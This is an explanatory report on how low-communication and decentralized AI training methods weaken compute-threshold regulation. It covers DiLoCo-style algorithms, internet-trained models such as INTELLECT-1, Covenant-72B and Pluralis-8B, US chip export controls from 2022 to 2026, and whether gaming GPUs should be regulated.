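# Governance Responses to Low-Communication and Decentralized AI Training

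## How split training weakens rules based on compute

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of computation, and developers have usually done it in a single data center with thousands of specialized chips connected by very fast cables. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have written rules around this arrangement, with duties that begin once a model or a computing site passes a certain size. Since 2023, researchers have published methods that let groups of chips in different places train one model over much slower connections, including ordinary internet lines. Developers who use these methods no longer need one very large site, and officials who look for large sites may miss the training run. Proposed responses range from adding up computing across data centers to building reporting functions into the chips.

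The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make a model, whereas a chip's speed is the number it performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion per second. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a size of cluster (a group of connected chips), above which a legal duty applies.

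### Why regulators watch compute

Regulators have few ways to identify the most capable models early. Capability tests can't be run until a model exists, and the number of users is unknown before release, but developers can estimate training compute before training begins. Heim and Koessler add that training compute takes little work to calculate and tracks capability, since models trained with more compute generally make fewer prediction errors and can do more. A company that rents out chips can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's model or data.

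*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make computing hardware useful for governance. Large-scale training is detectable because it often needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Suppliers can withhold chips from a buyer, which is much harder to do with data or algorithms. Computing power is easy to count, and a small number of firms dominate key steps in making the chips.

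Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and they recommend it only as a first filter before closer examination. They also argue that it is difficult to circumvent, because a developer who uses less compute will generally get a weaker model. That argument does not cover splitting, because a split run can use as much compute as a run in one building, and there may be nobody outside the project adding up the pieces.

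A developer that splits training across sites still crosses a threshold based on the amount of training compute and owes the duty attached to it, but the regulator loses an easy way to check. If the threshold is based on cluster size, the duty may never arise, because each site can stay below it.

### How several sites train one model

A language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. In each training step, the software runs a batch of text through the model and measures how badly the model predicted it. It then computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the error. The software uses the gradient to adjust the parameters slightly, then moves on to the next batch.

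To speed this up, developers use data parallelism. Each group of chips, called a worker, holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. After every step, the workers average their gradients and apply the same change, so the copies stay identical. The weakness of this method is the constant traffic between workers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which each step takes 4 seconds of computing and 60 seconds of exchange over the internet, so the chips spend only 6.25% of their time computing.

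Low-communication training cuts the traffic. Groups of chips work alone for many steps and exchange compressed updates only occasionally. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, set out the method on which much of the later work builds. With compression added, one round goes like this:

1. Every worker starts from the same parameters, θ.
2. Worker *i* trains its copy on its own share of the text for H steps, without contact with the others, and ends with slightly different parameters, θᵢ.
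3. The worker subtracts its result from the starting point. The difference, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, is its update.
4. The worker compresses the update and sends it.
5. The system averages the updates of all *k* workers: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) / k.
6. The system applies Δ to θ, every worker takes over the new shared parameters, and the next round begins.

In the simplest version of the last step, the new parameters are θ − Δ, which is the average of the workers' copies. Douillard and colleagues got better results by adding momentum, which carries some of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one. With an exchange every 500 steps, the chips in the example from Kryś and colleagues would spend over 97% of their time computing.

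The original experiments used small models of 60 to 400 million parameters. In the main experiment, eight workers exchanged updates every 500 steps and reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). Ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computing reached 15.30.

Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) added much heavier compression in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. Their method, SparseLoCo, divides an update into blocks of 4,096 values, sends only the largest values in each block, and rounds those to 2 bits. The worker adds the remainder to its next update, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent. The compression makes the trained model worse, and the effect grows with the number of workers and the time between exchanges. On a 512-million-parameter model, ordinary training ended with a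 loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 2.69. SparseLoCo, sending 64 values per block, ended at 2.74 with eight workers and an exchange every 15 steps, and at 3.21 with 32 workers and an exchange every 100 steps.

Large companies have ordinary engineering reasons to want split training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, describes a method in which groups of chips don't have to wait for one another, so a broken chip stops only its own group. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, the share of chip time spent on useful work rose from 40% with a single group to 86% with sixteen. The team's physical experiments used thousands of chips at most, so the results at larger scales rest on the simulation. Because a leading developer is working on split training to improve reliability, a regulator cannot treat it as a sign of bad intent.

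### What the connection has to carry

Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which chips can send data to one another. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives 400 gigabits a second or more as standard in modern data centers. For a consumer internet line, it uses 100 megabits a second, which is 4,000 times slower.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, an update that stores each value in 2 bytes is 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits.

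| Size of the update | Connection | Time to send it once |
|---|---|---|
| 140 GB, uncompressed | 400 Gbit/s | about 3 seconds |
| 140 GB, uncompressed | 100 Mbit/s | about 3 hours |
| 0.96 GB, after 146-fold compression | 100 Mbit/s | about 77 seconds |
| 1.9 GB, after 73-fold compression | 100 Mbit/s | about 153 seconds |

The 146-fold figure comes from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a model over the internet with SparseLoCo. The training settings keep 64 of every 4,096 values and use 14 bits for each, 2 for the value and 12 for its position. That makes an update 146 times smaller if the original values take 4 bytes each. This example uses 2-byte values, so the reduction is about 73-fold and 153 seconds is the fairer estimate.

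The correction doubles the time but doesn't change the conclusion. If the workers compute for 20 minutes between exchanges, a 153-second pause takes up about 11% of the total time, while a three-hour pause would take up about 90%.

These estimates are deliberately simple. They count one update sent one way over a line that always runs at full speed. They leave out network delays, compression time, and the data each worker has to receive from the others, all of which can lengthen the wait. Some newer methods shorten it by sending updates while the chips keep computing. Inside a data center, engineers also spread traffic over many links, so the 3-second figure applies to a single link, not a real cluster.

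### Distributed and decentralized training

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralized training, which policy debates often conflate. In distributed training, one organization coordinates training across physically distant sites. Their example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained using several data centers. Decentralized training uses computers that many parties contribute, with no organization in full control. A permissionless network is a decentralized network that anyone may join without approval.

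Other writers use the words differently. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* applies "decentralized" to a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, which Kryś and colleagues would call distributed. (Epoch AI, a research organization, thinks developers are likely to build single sites of several gigawatts before they split training across sites in this way.) The distinction matters for enforcement because a regulator can question, inspect and fine the company behind a distributed run, while a decentralized run may have dozens of contributors in different countries, none of whom is accountable for the whole run.

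Kryś and colleagues name four problems for governance, including compute structuring, which means splitting or altering a training job so that no part of it reaches a threshold. Low-communication methods make this more practical. A cloud provider that sees only its own part of the job has little evidence of structuring unless providers share information. Monitoring might catch some cases, though a determined developer could probably evade it.

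Proliferation is the spread of advanced capabilities to more people. Groups that can't afford a large data center might pool their chips to train a model and publish it. This would probably matter most if the companies that now release their models openly stopped doing so.

Splitting training across smaller sites makes it harder to detect, because each site draws less power and attracts less attention. A run would also be harder to shut down in a true peer-to-peer network, where the computers coordinate among themselves and, when one drops out, the rest reorganize and continue. According to a 2025 paper, no training protocol was yet fully decentralized, although some developers had made that their stated goal.

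The paper argues about what the methods make possible. It does not measure how often anyone has tried to structure compute, and it describes the likelihood as uncertain. It also says the largest companies will probably stay ahead, because low-communication training changes where the chips can be located but does not reduce the number a developer needs. For the same reason, it says export controls on chips will probably remain relevant. The paper also describes benefits of decentralization. Owners of private data could contribute to a model without handing the data over, and cheap, collectively owned models could check the power of a few firms.

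### Two training runs over the internet

INTELLECT-1 was an early demonstration of split training at a model size that people might use. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the startup Prime Intellect trained a model of 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) over 42 days in late 2024. Thirty contributors supplied machines on three continents, with at most 112 Nvidia H100 chips running at once. The machines synchronized after every 100 steps, or about 38 minutes of computing. Each synchronization took a median of 103 seconds when all the machines were in the United States and 469 seconds when they were spread around the world. The system coped with machines joining and leaving, but when 4 of 12 dropped out together, the team chose to go back to a saved copy of the model.

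A standard estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. For INTELLECT-1 it gives about 6×10^22 FLOP.

Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues reported in March 2026, used about eight times as much compute, or roughly 4.8×10^23 FLOP for 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. The run was also permissionless. At least 70 participants took part, with up to 20 contributing to any one round, and the organizers expected each to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing, or 30 steps, followed by an exchange that reportedly averaged 70 seconds. That is faster than the arithmetic above would predict. At the reported upload speed of 110 megabits a second, sending an update of this size would take about 140 seconds, so the 70-second average cannot be used to check the example.

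The resulting model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much data. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, it scored 80.6% against LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%. According to the paper, the comparison is not fully controlled because the models differ in their data and training recipes.

Neither run comes near the amounts of compute that concern regulators most. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the 10^25 FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* reports that even the largest internet training runs use about 1,000 times less compute than more centralized training. One of its examples is Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model. By the same formula, Covenant-72B used less than twice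 as much compute as Consilience, so the gap remains wide.

Both teams also worked in the open, and INTELLECT-1 had a public dashboard. Their results are good evidence that training over slow connections works, but they don't show how easily an inspector would notice a run whose organizers wanted to hide it. Despite its open membership, Covenant-72B depended on a validator program that chose the contributions for each round and on commercial storage from Cloudflare. An authority that wanted to interrupt such a run could have started with either the validator or the storage.

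### Proposed responses and the evidence for them

The main proposals rest on different kinds of evidence, but estimates of the burden on legitimate users and forecasts of how fast split training will grow are relevant to all of them.

- Export controls can limit interconnect bandwidth or chip speed. The US measure of speed is total processing performance (TPP), roughly trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Governments have already tried such rules, so there is a record to examine.
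- Authorities could add up compute across sites and customers. This relies on know-your-customer checks, in which a provider establishes who a customer is and who owns it. Precedents from other institutions can show whether that sort of record-keeping is workable.
- Providers could use workload classification, which means inferring from usage data whether a computing job is AI training. Here the evidence consists of detection algorithms and experiments.
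- Governments could require owners to register smaller clusters, with size expressed in H100-equivalents (computing power as a number of Nvidia H100 chips). Rahman supports this with a simulation, which is only as good as its assumptions about training at scales nobody has tested.
- Chips could provide attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about their identity, state or activity. The evidence is mostly engineering proposals.
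- Legislators could make the operators of permissionless networks liable for what happens on them. Court cases about other kinds of network offer some guidance.
- Countries could share information about runs that cross borders, and existing international bodies provide the precedents.

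## Interconnect bandwidth limits in export controls, 2022 to 2026

From October 2022 to November 2023, whether Nvidia could sell its best chips in China without a US license depended partly on how fast each chip could exchange data with other chips. The US government set this limit to slow China's military use of AI and did not have split training in mind, but the episode gives some evidence of how a bandwidth limit affects developers working under it.

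### The 2022 rule

The rule appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The Bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. Exporters needed a license to send a chip to China if it met both of these conditions:

- Its transfer rate was at least 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s), adding up both directions over all inputs and outputs. Connections to the chip's working memory did not count.
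- Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, was at least 4,800.

Nvidia's A100 met both conditions for the license requirement. Its links ran at 600 GB/s, which met the first, and it performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which put it just over the second limit (312 × 16 = 4,992). Because the requirement applied only to chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the links, however fast the chip could calculate. It released the A800, a version of the A100 with links of 400 GB/s, and later the H800, a similar version of the H100. Avoiding the requirement mattered because the Bureau reviewed most license applications under a presumption of denial.

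Under a separate bandwidth test, the same rule put chips with a transfer rate of 150 GB/s or more on a lower-level list, whatever their processing speed. That list required licenses only for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea.

### How DeepSeek trained on the H800

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 language model on a single cluster of 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Nvidia's NVLink connected the eight chips in each server, and InfiniBand, a type of fast data center network, connected the servers.

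*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes the slower links as a significant challenge. The H800's NVLink bandwidth was 400 GB/s, down from 900 GB/s. To compensate, DeepSeek gave each server eight InfiniBand cards rated at 400 gigabits a second, or 50 GB/s per card in each direction. It also avoided tensor parallelism during training. That method splits the arithmetic within each layer of the model across several chips, which must exchange partial results before starting the next layer, so slow links repeatedly delay them.

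DeepSeek's engineers divided the model in other ways. They used pipeline parallelism with 16 stages, in which each group of chips holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next group. V3 also contains many specialized sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process any given token. The engineers spread these over 64 chips in eight servers. They wrote their own communication software and scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while calculating. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, this schedule can completely overlap the main types of communication with calculation.

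A transfer takes 2.25 times as long at 400 GB/s as at 900 GB/s. If chips with the faster links spend 10% of each training step waiting for data, the slower links make the step 0.9 + (0.1 × 2.25) = 1.125 times as long, an increase of 12.5%. If the chips can compute during the whole transfer, the slower links add no time to the step.

DeepSeek showed that a capable team could train a large model under the 2022 limit by changing its methods. It is harder to judge how much the limit hindered DeepSeek, because the company did not run the same training on H100s. The extra engineering may have been expensive, and a less skilled team might have lost more time. The H800 was also only mildly restricted. Apart from its slower links, the main reduction was in 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training rarely uses. A much lower bandwidth limit could have had a larger effect.

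DeepSeek's run is also weak evidence of how the same limit would affect a developer training across chips in different cities, because all of DeepSeek's chips were in one cluster with a fast network between the servers.

### Why the United States dropped the test

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the transfer rate from its export control conditions. Its press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) attributes the change to public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the first rule's effect on national security.

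In its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The passage names no chips and gives no figures, but the description fits the A800 and H800.

The main control now applied to a chip that met either of two conditions:

- a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800; or
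- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

Performance density is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The Bureau added it because buyers could otherwise obtain more of the smaller chips and combine them to match the power of the restricted ones. A second tier covered somewhat weaker chips, some of which exporters could ship after notifying the government. The A800 calculates as fast as the A100, so it fell under the first condition, and its slower links no longer exempted it.

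In the document, the Bureau says in reply to a comment that it "retains" the transfer rate, but the new thresholds don't include one and the press release says the Bureau removed it.

### Which links a limit can affect

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Ramiah and colleagues warn that networking restrictions are "increasingly questionable" because developers can now distribute large-scale training with about a hundredth of the interconnect bandwidth. This reduction is much larger than the cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. However, a split training run uses at least two kinds of link, and the reduction does not apply equally to all of them.

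| Link | Example of speed | What it carries | Effect of rare synchronization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a server | NVLink on the H800: 400 GB/s, both directions together | Partial results, many times in each step | Little or none |
| Between servers in a data center | One InfiniBand card: 50 GB/s each way | Partial results within a worker, and updates between workers | Cuts the updates, but not the partial results |
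| Between sites | Internet line of 100 megabits a second: 0.0125 GB/s | Compressed updates | Cuts nearly all the traffic |

Limiting the interconnect bandwidth of chips has no practical effect on training between sites. A limit of 600 GB/s allows 300 GB/s in each direction, which is 24,000 times the speed of the internet line in the table. A limit low enough to interfere with the exchange of updates between sites would make the chips nearly useless for any job that needs more than one of them. Kryś and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that large companies could also synchronize distant data centers over "dark fibre", which is optical cable already in the ground but not in use. To restrict these connections, an authority would have to regulate networks, for example by capping internet bandwidth.

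The 2023 rule also restricts exports for use in Chinese supercomputers, which it defines by the amount of computing power within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. In answer to a question about that definition, the Bureau said that computers connected over the internet across long distances would not qualify. Exporters still need a license for each controlled chip in such a system.

**Between servers**, the effect depends on the size of the model. If a worker's copy of the model fits in one server, as it could in Covenant-72B, the worker doesn't need a fast network. Larger models need more chips. DeepSeek's arrangement had 16 stages with experts spread over 64 chips, so one complete set of experts took 1,024 chips, or half the cluster. A developer could fit the model onto fewer chips, but would still need many servers and a fast network to connect them.

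A limit on data center networks could slow down a training run split across sites if each site trained a very large model. The 2022 rule instead applied to the transfer rate of individual chips, and the Bureau later explained that it had not intended to control telecommunications equipment such as routers and switches.

Synchronizing rarely between sites does almost nothing to reduce the bandwidth needed inside a server. Training needs several times as much memory as the model itself, because it also stores gradients and other records. The chips in a worker therefore have to share the model and exchange partial results in every step, even if the worker contacts the other sites only once an hour. Nvidia slowed the links between these chips in the A800 and H800, so the 2022 limit slightly affected a part of the system that training split across sites still depends on.

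### The shift to memory

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had too little computing power to exceed the 2023 limits, but its memory was faster than the H100's. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed in a regulatory filing that the US government required an export license for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This made interconnect bandwidth a criterion again, though only relative to the H20. The government began granting licenses for the H20 in August 2025.

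Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read and write its working memory, known as DRAM. It matters most when a model is producing text, because the chip has to read all the parameters involved to generate each token. If a model has 70 billion parameters stored in 1 byte each, that is 70 gigabytes, so a chip with a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s can generate at most about 93 tokens a second for a single user. With half the bandwidth, the maximum is about 46. Operators can generate more tokens in total by serving many users at once, because one reading of the parameters then produces a token for each of them.

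Ordinary training processes thousands of tokens together, so calculation speed limits it more often than memory bandwidth does. A limit on memory bandwidth therefore tends to affect the use of models more than their initial training. This distinction is less clear for reasoning models, which developers train partly by having them generate many long answers and rewarding the good ones. Kryś and colleagues note that this method can involve a thousand rounds of generating text for every one that updates the model. It also needs little communication between machines, so it is well suited to decentralized training. A memory limit could have some effect on this kind of training, even though an interconnect limit would have almost none.

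In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made memory bandwidth a published criterion and loosened the controls. Exporters still need a license to send advanced chips from the United States to China or Macau, but the Bureau now decides case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The Bureau gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The new TPP limit is more than four times the 4,800 at which the 2023 license requirement begins.

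Applicants have to state the chip's interconnect bandwidth, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to confirm it. The policy sets no maximum, so bandwidth does not affect which chips qualify.

Other conditions in the policy are probably more relevant to split training. For each product, the total TPP of chips sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total sold to US customers. This cap still affects training split across distant sites, which needs just as many chips. The exporter must also describe how the recipient checks its customers and list remote users from China and seven other places.

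### Would tighter limits work?

Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus on networking equipment inside servers and on the bandwidth and latency (the delay before data arrives) of chip memory. They think this might control the use of chips for large-scale training more precisely. They make the suggestion in two sentences, without proposing thresholds or estimating the effect.

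It has a sound technical basis, since low-communication training does the least to reduce the load on these parts of the system. According to the paper, fast memory also often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, so a developer can't easily replace it with something cheaper.

The main reason for doubt is that DeepSeek's engineers coped with slower links inside the server by changing how they divided the model and by making more use of the network between servers. A limit that covered both kinds of link would be harder to work around, but it would also restrict far more equipment. Kryś and colleagues say it is an open question whether researchers can achieve communication savings like DiLoCo's in tensor and pipeline parallelism. If they can, limits on links inside the server will become much less effective too.

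Limits on interconnect or memory cannot target training alone, because other work uses the same links and memory. Export controls also do not affect chips that a developer already owns or training runs inside the exporting country. Tighter limits might make split training slower and more expensive for some foreign developers, but they would be a poor way to detect it, and there is no good evidence that they would prevent it.

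### Costs to ordinary buyers

A bandwidth limit affects everyone who buys the chip, whatever they use it for. Companies that only run models for customers may also depend on fast links. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* says it can still be useful for reducing delay when the model answers users. Slower links make tensor parallelism less effective.

The controls also burden exporters, and small firms may find compliance hardest. In comments on the 2022 rule, one respondent said that the controls affected tens of millions of items, each of which needed analysis, marking or other handling. Another warned that firms without specialist knowledge would refuse lawful sales to be safe. One asked how to calculate the transfer rate. The Bureau disagreed that only a few experts could understand the rule, but it simplified the calculations in 2023 and exempted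 many consumer chips. At the same time, it extended the license requirement to more countries. It said it would generally approve applications for most of those not under a US arms embargo, but buyers there would still have to wait for a decision.

For the January 2026 policy, the Bureau expects 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork. The hour estimate seems too low even on the Bureau's own figures, since 100 applications at the stated 29.7 minutes each would take 49.5 hours. Those hours are also a small part of the burden on applicants, who have to show that exports won't delay orders from American customers and arrange the laboratory tests.

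Chips made abroad have to enter the United States for testing. In *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, Covington & Burling lawyers Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026) expect these chips to also incur a new 25% import duty when they enter, which would be $7,500 on a chip worth $30,000.

Some Chinese buyers may not get H200 chips even if they are willing to pay. Flanagan and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese government has told several companies it will not approve imports of the chip, except for users such as academic research institutions.

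## Whether controls should reach gaming and consumer GPUs

A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs many simple calculations at once, which suits it both to drawing video game images and to training AI models. Nvidia sells the H100 for data centers and RTX cards for gaming PCs and workstations. Rules written for data center chips mostly exclude gaming cards, but decentralized training lets the owners of gaming cards combine them to train a model.

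### How US export rules treat gaming cards

The RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card in 2022, performs about 661 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. This gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,285, above the 4,800 limit in the October 2022 rule. The card fell outside the license requirement only because its links were slow, at about 64 GB/s. When the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the link condition in October 2023, the card came under control, and Nvidia disclosed this to investors that month.

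The Bureau of Industry and Security still treated gaming cards more leniently than chips "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". For exports to China, the 2023 rule worked as follows:

| Chip | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Not for data centers, TPP below 4,800 | No license under this control |
| Not for data centers, TPP of 4,800 or more | License, unless the exporter gives notice and the Bureau does not object |
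| For data centers, second tier | Same notice option |
| For data centers, top tier | License, with a presumption of denial |

The notice option is called License Exception Notified Advanced Computing. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes it as a notification requirement for "a small number of high-end gaming chips". The exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify the Bureau before the first shipment. Officials then have 25 days to review the sale. The exception does not cover military users. It requires no notice when a buyer transfers the cards to someone else inside China.

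Whether a chip counts as a consumer or data center product depends partly on how it is marketed. According to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024), a notice should include documents showing what the maker designed the chip for and how it markets it. Chip factories and packaging firms face a stricter test. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* explains that they must presume certain advanced chips are restricted data center products unless they can rebut this, for example with a statement from an approved designer.

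Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with slower cards for China:

- The RTX 4090D (December 2023) has fewer active processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700.
- The RTX 5090D (January 2025) has a TPP of about 4,750 but kept the 32 GB of memory of the standard RTX 5090.
- The RTX 5090D V2 (August 2025) has 24 GB of memory, and its memory bandwidth is 1,344 GB/s instead of 1,792.

The Russian review *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2* (Воробьев, 2026) found that the RTX 5090D V2 trails the standard card by only about 5% in games at high resolutions, and that its limits matter mainly for AI work. Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* reports that AI developers in China use the card anyway because they cannot get Nvidia's more powerful chips.

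By late 2026, access to these cards in China depended on the Chinese government as well as the American one. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Chinese customs had added the RTX 5090 D V2 to a list of banned goods on May 15, 2026. The card maker Colorful denied that China had ever banned it (Mujtaba, 2026, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*). In November, Downing (2026) wrote in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that export-compliant cards were running short in China.

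A standard RTX 5090 is within the speed and memory limits that the US Bureau of Industry and Security set in January 2026 for case-by-case review. But the Bureau's examples were all data center chips, so it is unclear how officials would treat an application for a gaming card.

### How a gaming card compares with an H100

Nvidia's specifications for the RTX 5090 and the standard server version of the H100 give these figures:

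| | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in 16-bit training arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 210 | 989 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Link to other chips, both directions | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 575 watts | 700 watts |

At these speeds, matching 1,000 H100s takes about 4,700 RTX 5090s (989 ÷ 210 × 1,000). Matching their TPP takes only about 2,400, because the H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and the RTX 5090 about 6,700. The two counts differ because Nvidia halves the speed of its gaming cards when they add up results at the higher precision that training normally uses, and TPP doesn't reflect this. A rule based on TPP would count each gaming card as roughly twice as fast as it is in ordinary training.

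Even 4,700 gaming cards would get less training done than 1,000 H100s. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 32 GB card can hold about 2 billion parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters would need at least 35 of these cards or 14 H100s, not counting working memory. The gaming cards would also have to exchange partial results over much slower links than H100s use.

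Adding more workers also increases the compute needed for training. Epoch AI calculates that low-communication training with eight workers needs about 1.5 times as much compute as training with one to get the same result. A simple extrapolation to 10,000 workers gives six times as much, though nobody has tested the method at that scale.

### The Pluralis run on mixed hardware

In 2026 the company Pluralis trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, largely on consumer and workstation cards connected over the internet. *Agora*, the company's own report (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), describes a 40-day run from May 14 to June 23 that processed 500 billion tokens. The run used about 3.1×10^22 FLOP, half as much as INTELLECT-1 and about 1/325 of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

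No card had to hold the whole model because Pluralis used pipeline parallelism, as DeepSeek did. It divided the model's 32 layers into seven stages, and several machines held copies of each stage. A coordinating program passed the results from stage to stage. Without compression, each transfer would have carried 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds on a 200-megabit-per-second connection. Pluralis designed the model so that these transfers were about 100 times smaller. Machines holding the same stage kept their copies similar by averaging a random 5% of their parameters every 20 steps.

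The training loss stayed only slightly above that of a comparison run in a data center. The comparison run used the same compression and lasted less than half as many steps. It therefore shows that the unreliable machines and connections did little harm, but not how much the compression affected the loss. For each unit of nominal speed, the network processed 63% as many tokens as an H100 cluster training a similar model.

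Over the 40 days, 330 outside machines took part, with a limit of about 60 at a time. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) put the number of GPUs in the "thousands", which the developers' report does not support. An earlier and much shorter run of a 7.5-billion-parameter model involved more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs, according to Pluralis.

Many contributors seem to have used servers rather than home computers. Their median machine had 504 GB of system memory, many times what a gaming PC needs, and Pluralis' *What is Agora?* says its runs include cloud machines and small commercial operators as well as home computers. Of the outside machines, 55% had consumer cards (RTX 4090s and 5090s), and the rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a data center card. Pluralis also ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines, which supplied about 30%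 of the network's nominal speed.

The network had the nominal speed of about 40 H100s but did the work of about 25. The run shows that gaming cards can help train a mid-sized model, but the amount of computing was small.

At the same 63% efficiency, replacing 1,000 H100s would take about 7,500 RTX 5090s running all day. If owners lent their cards for only eight hours a day, it would take about 22,500. Both figures are probably too low, because they assume that a method tested on about 100 machines would work as well on thousands.

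### The case for including them

Owners of gaming cards don't have to register them, and together the cards have a lot of computing power. One million RTX 5090s would have the nominal speed of about 212,000 H100s. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest data centers held about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

Consumer GPUs can now be used in large training runs despite their limited memory, because each can hold one part of a model. Epoch AI points out that splitting a model this way becomes more efficient as models get wider, because the amount of computation grows faster than the traffic between machines.

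Reaching a legal threshold would take a large but imaginable number of consumer GPUs. At the pace of the Pluralis run, about 13,000 similar machines could perform 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. An exemption for gaming cards would also encourage developers to use them in place of regulated chips, as some in China already do because they have nothing better.

### The case against

A rule that covered individual owners would affect a very large number of people but little of the world's AI computing power. One million RTX 5090s would add only about 1.4% to the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide. To track those cards, an authority would need up to a million registrations and a way to follow cards through resale. Checking the register would mean inspecting private homes, where almost all owners would be using their cards for games or video editing.

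Few of these owners are likely to join a training run. During the Pluralis run, computers at 612 internet addresses tried to join, and 208 got in. The main obstacle was the limit on places, so these figures don't show how many people might join a larger or better-paid project. Both are still tiny compared with the number of people who own a suitable card. A typical home connection may also be too slow. Pluralis required a download speed of 200 megabits a second, while Epoch AI puts typical home upload speeds at about 60.

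Many universities and independent researchers buy gaming cards because they can't afford data center chips, so registration or purchase limits would burden them far more than they would a large AI company. Both groups are among the owners whose hardware Avraham and colleagues want to use.

Manufacturers could instead build limits into the cards. The RTX 5090D V2 suggests that this need not hurt gamers much, but it might not prevent split training, because the card has the 24 GB of memory that Pluralis required. A lower memory limit would exclude more cards from training, but it would also affect people who use them for 3D graphics or to run AI models at home. Export limits also have commercial costs. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive worries that Chinese AI companies will abandon American hardware altogether.

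### Bulk sales and large sites

Governments could require sellers to report large orders without registering individual owners. The notice system for exports is already similar. Each notice includes a quantity and a total value, and can cover several shipments to the same user. Within a country, sellers might have to report any order of 100 or more high-end cards. One hundred RTX 5090s equal about 21 H100s. An organization buying the 7,500 cards in the earlier example would trigger up to 75 reports.

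The reports would be most useful for finding a single organization building up a large stock of cards. They would not reveal a network of volunteers who each owned one or two, and they would miss cards sold before the rule began. A determined buyer could probably avoid being reported. Many reports would concern internet cafés, animation studios and computer shops, so officials would need a quick way to dismiss ordinary purchases. Wholesalers would need an exemption for sales to retailers, or nearly every delivery would trigger a report.

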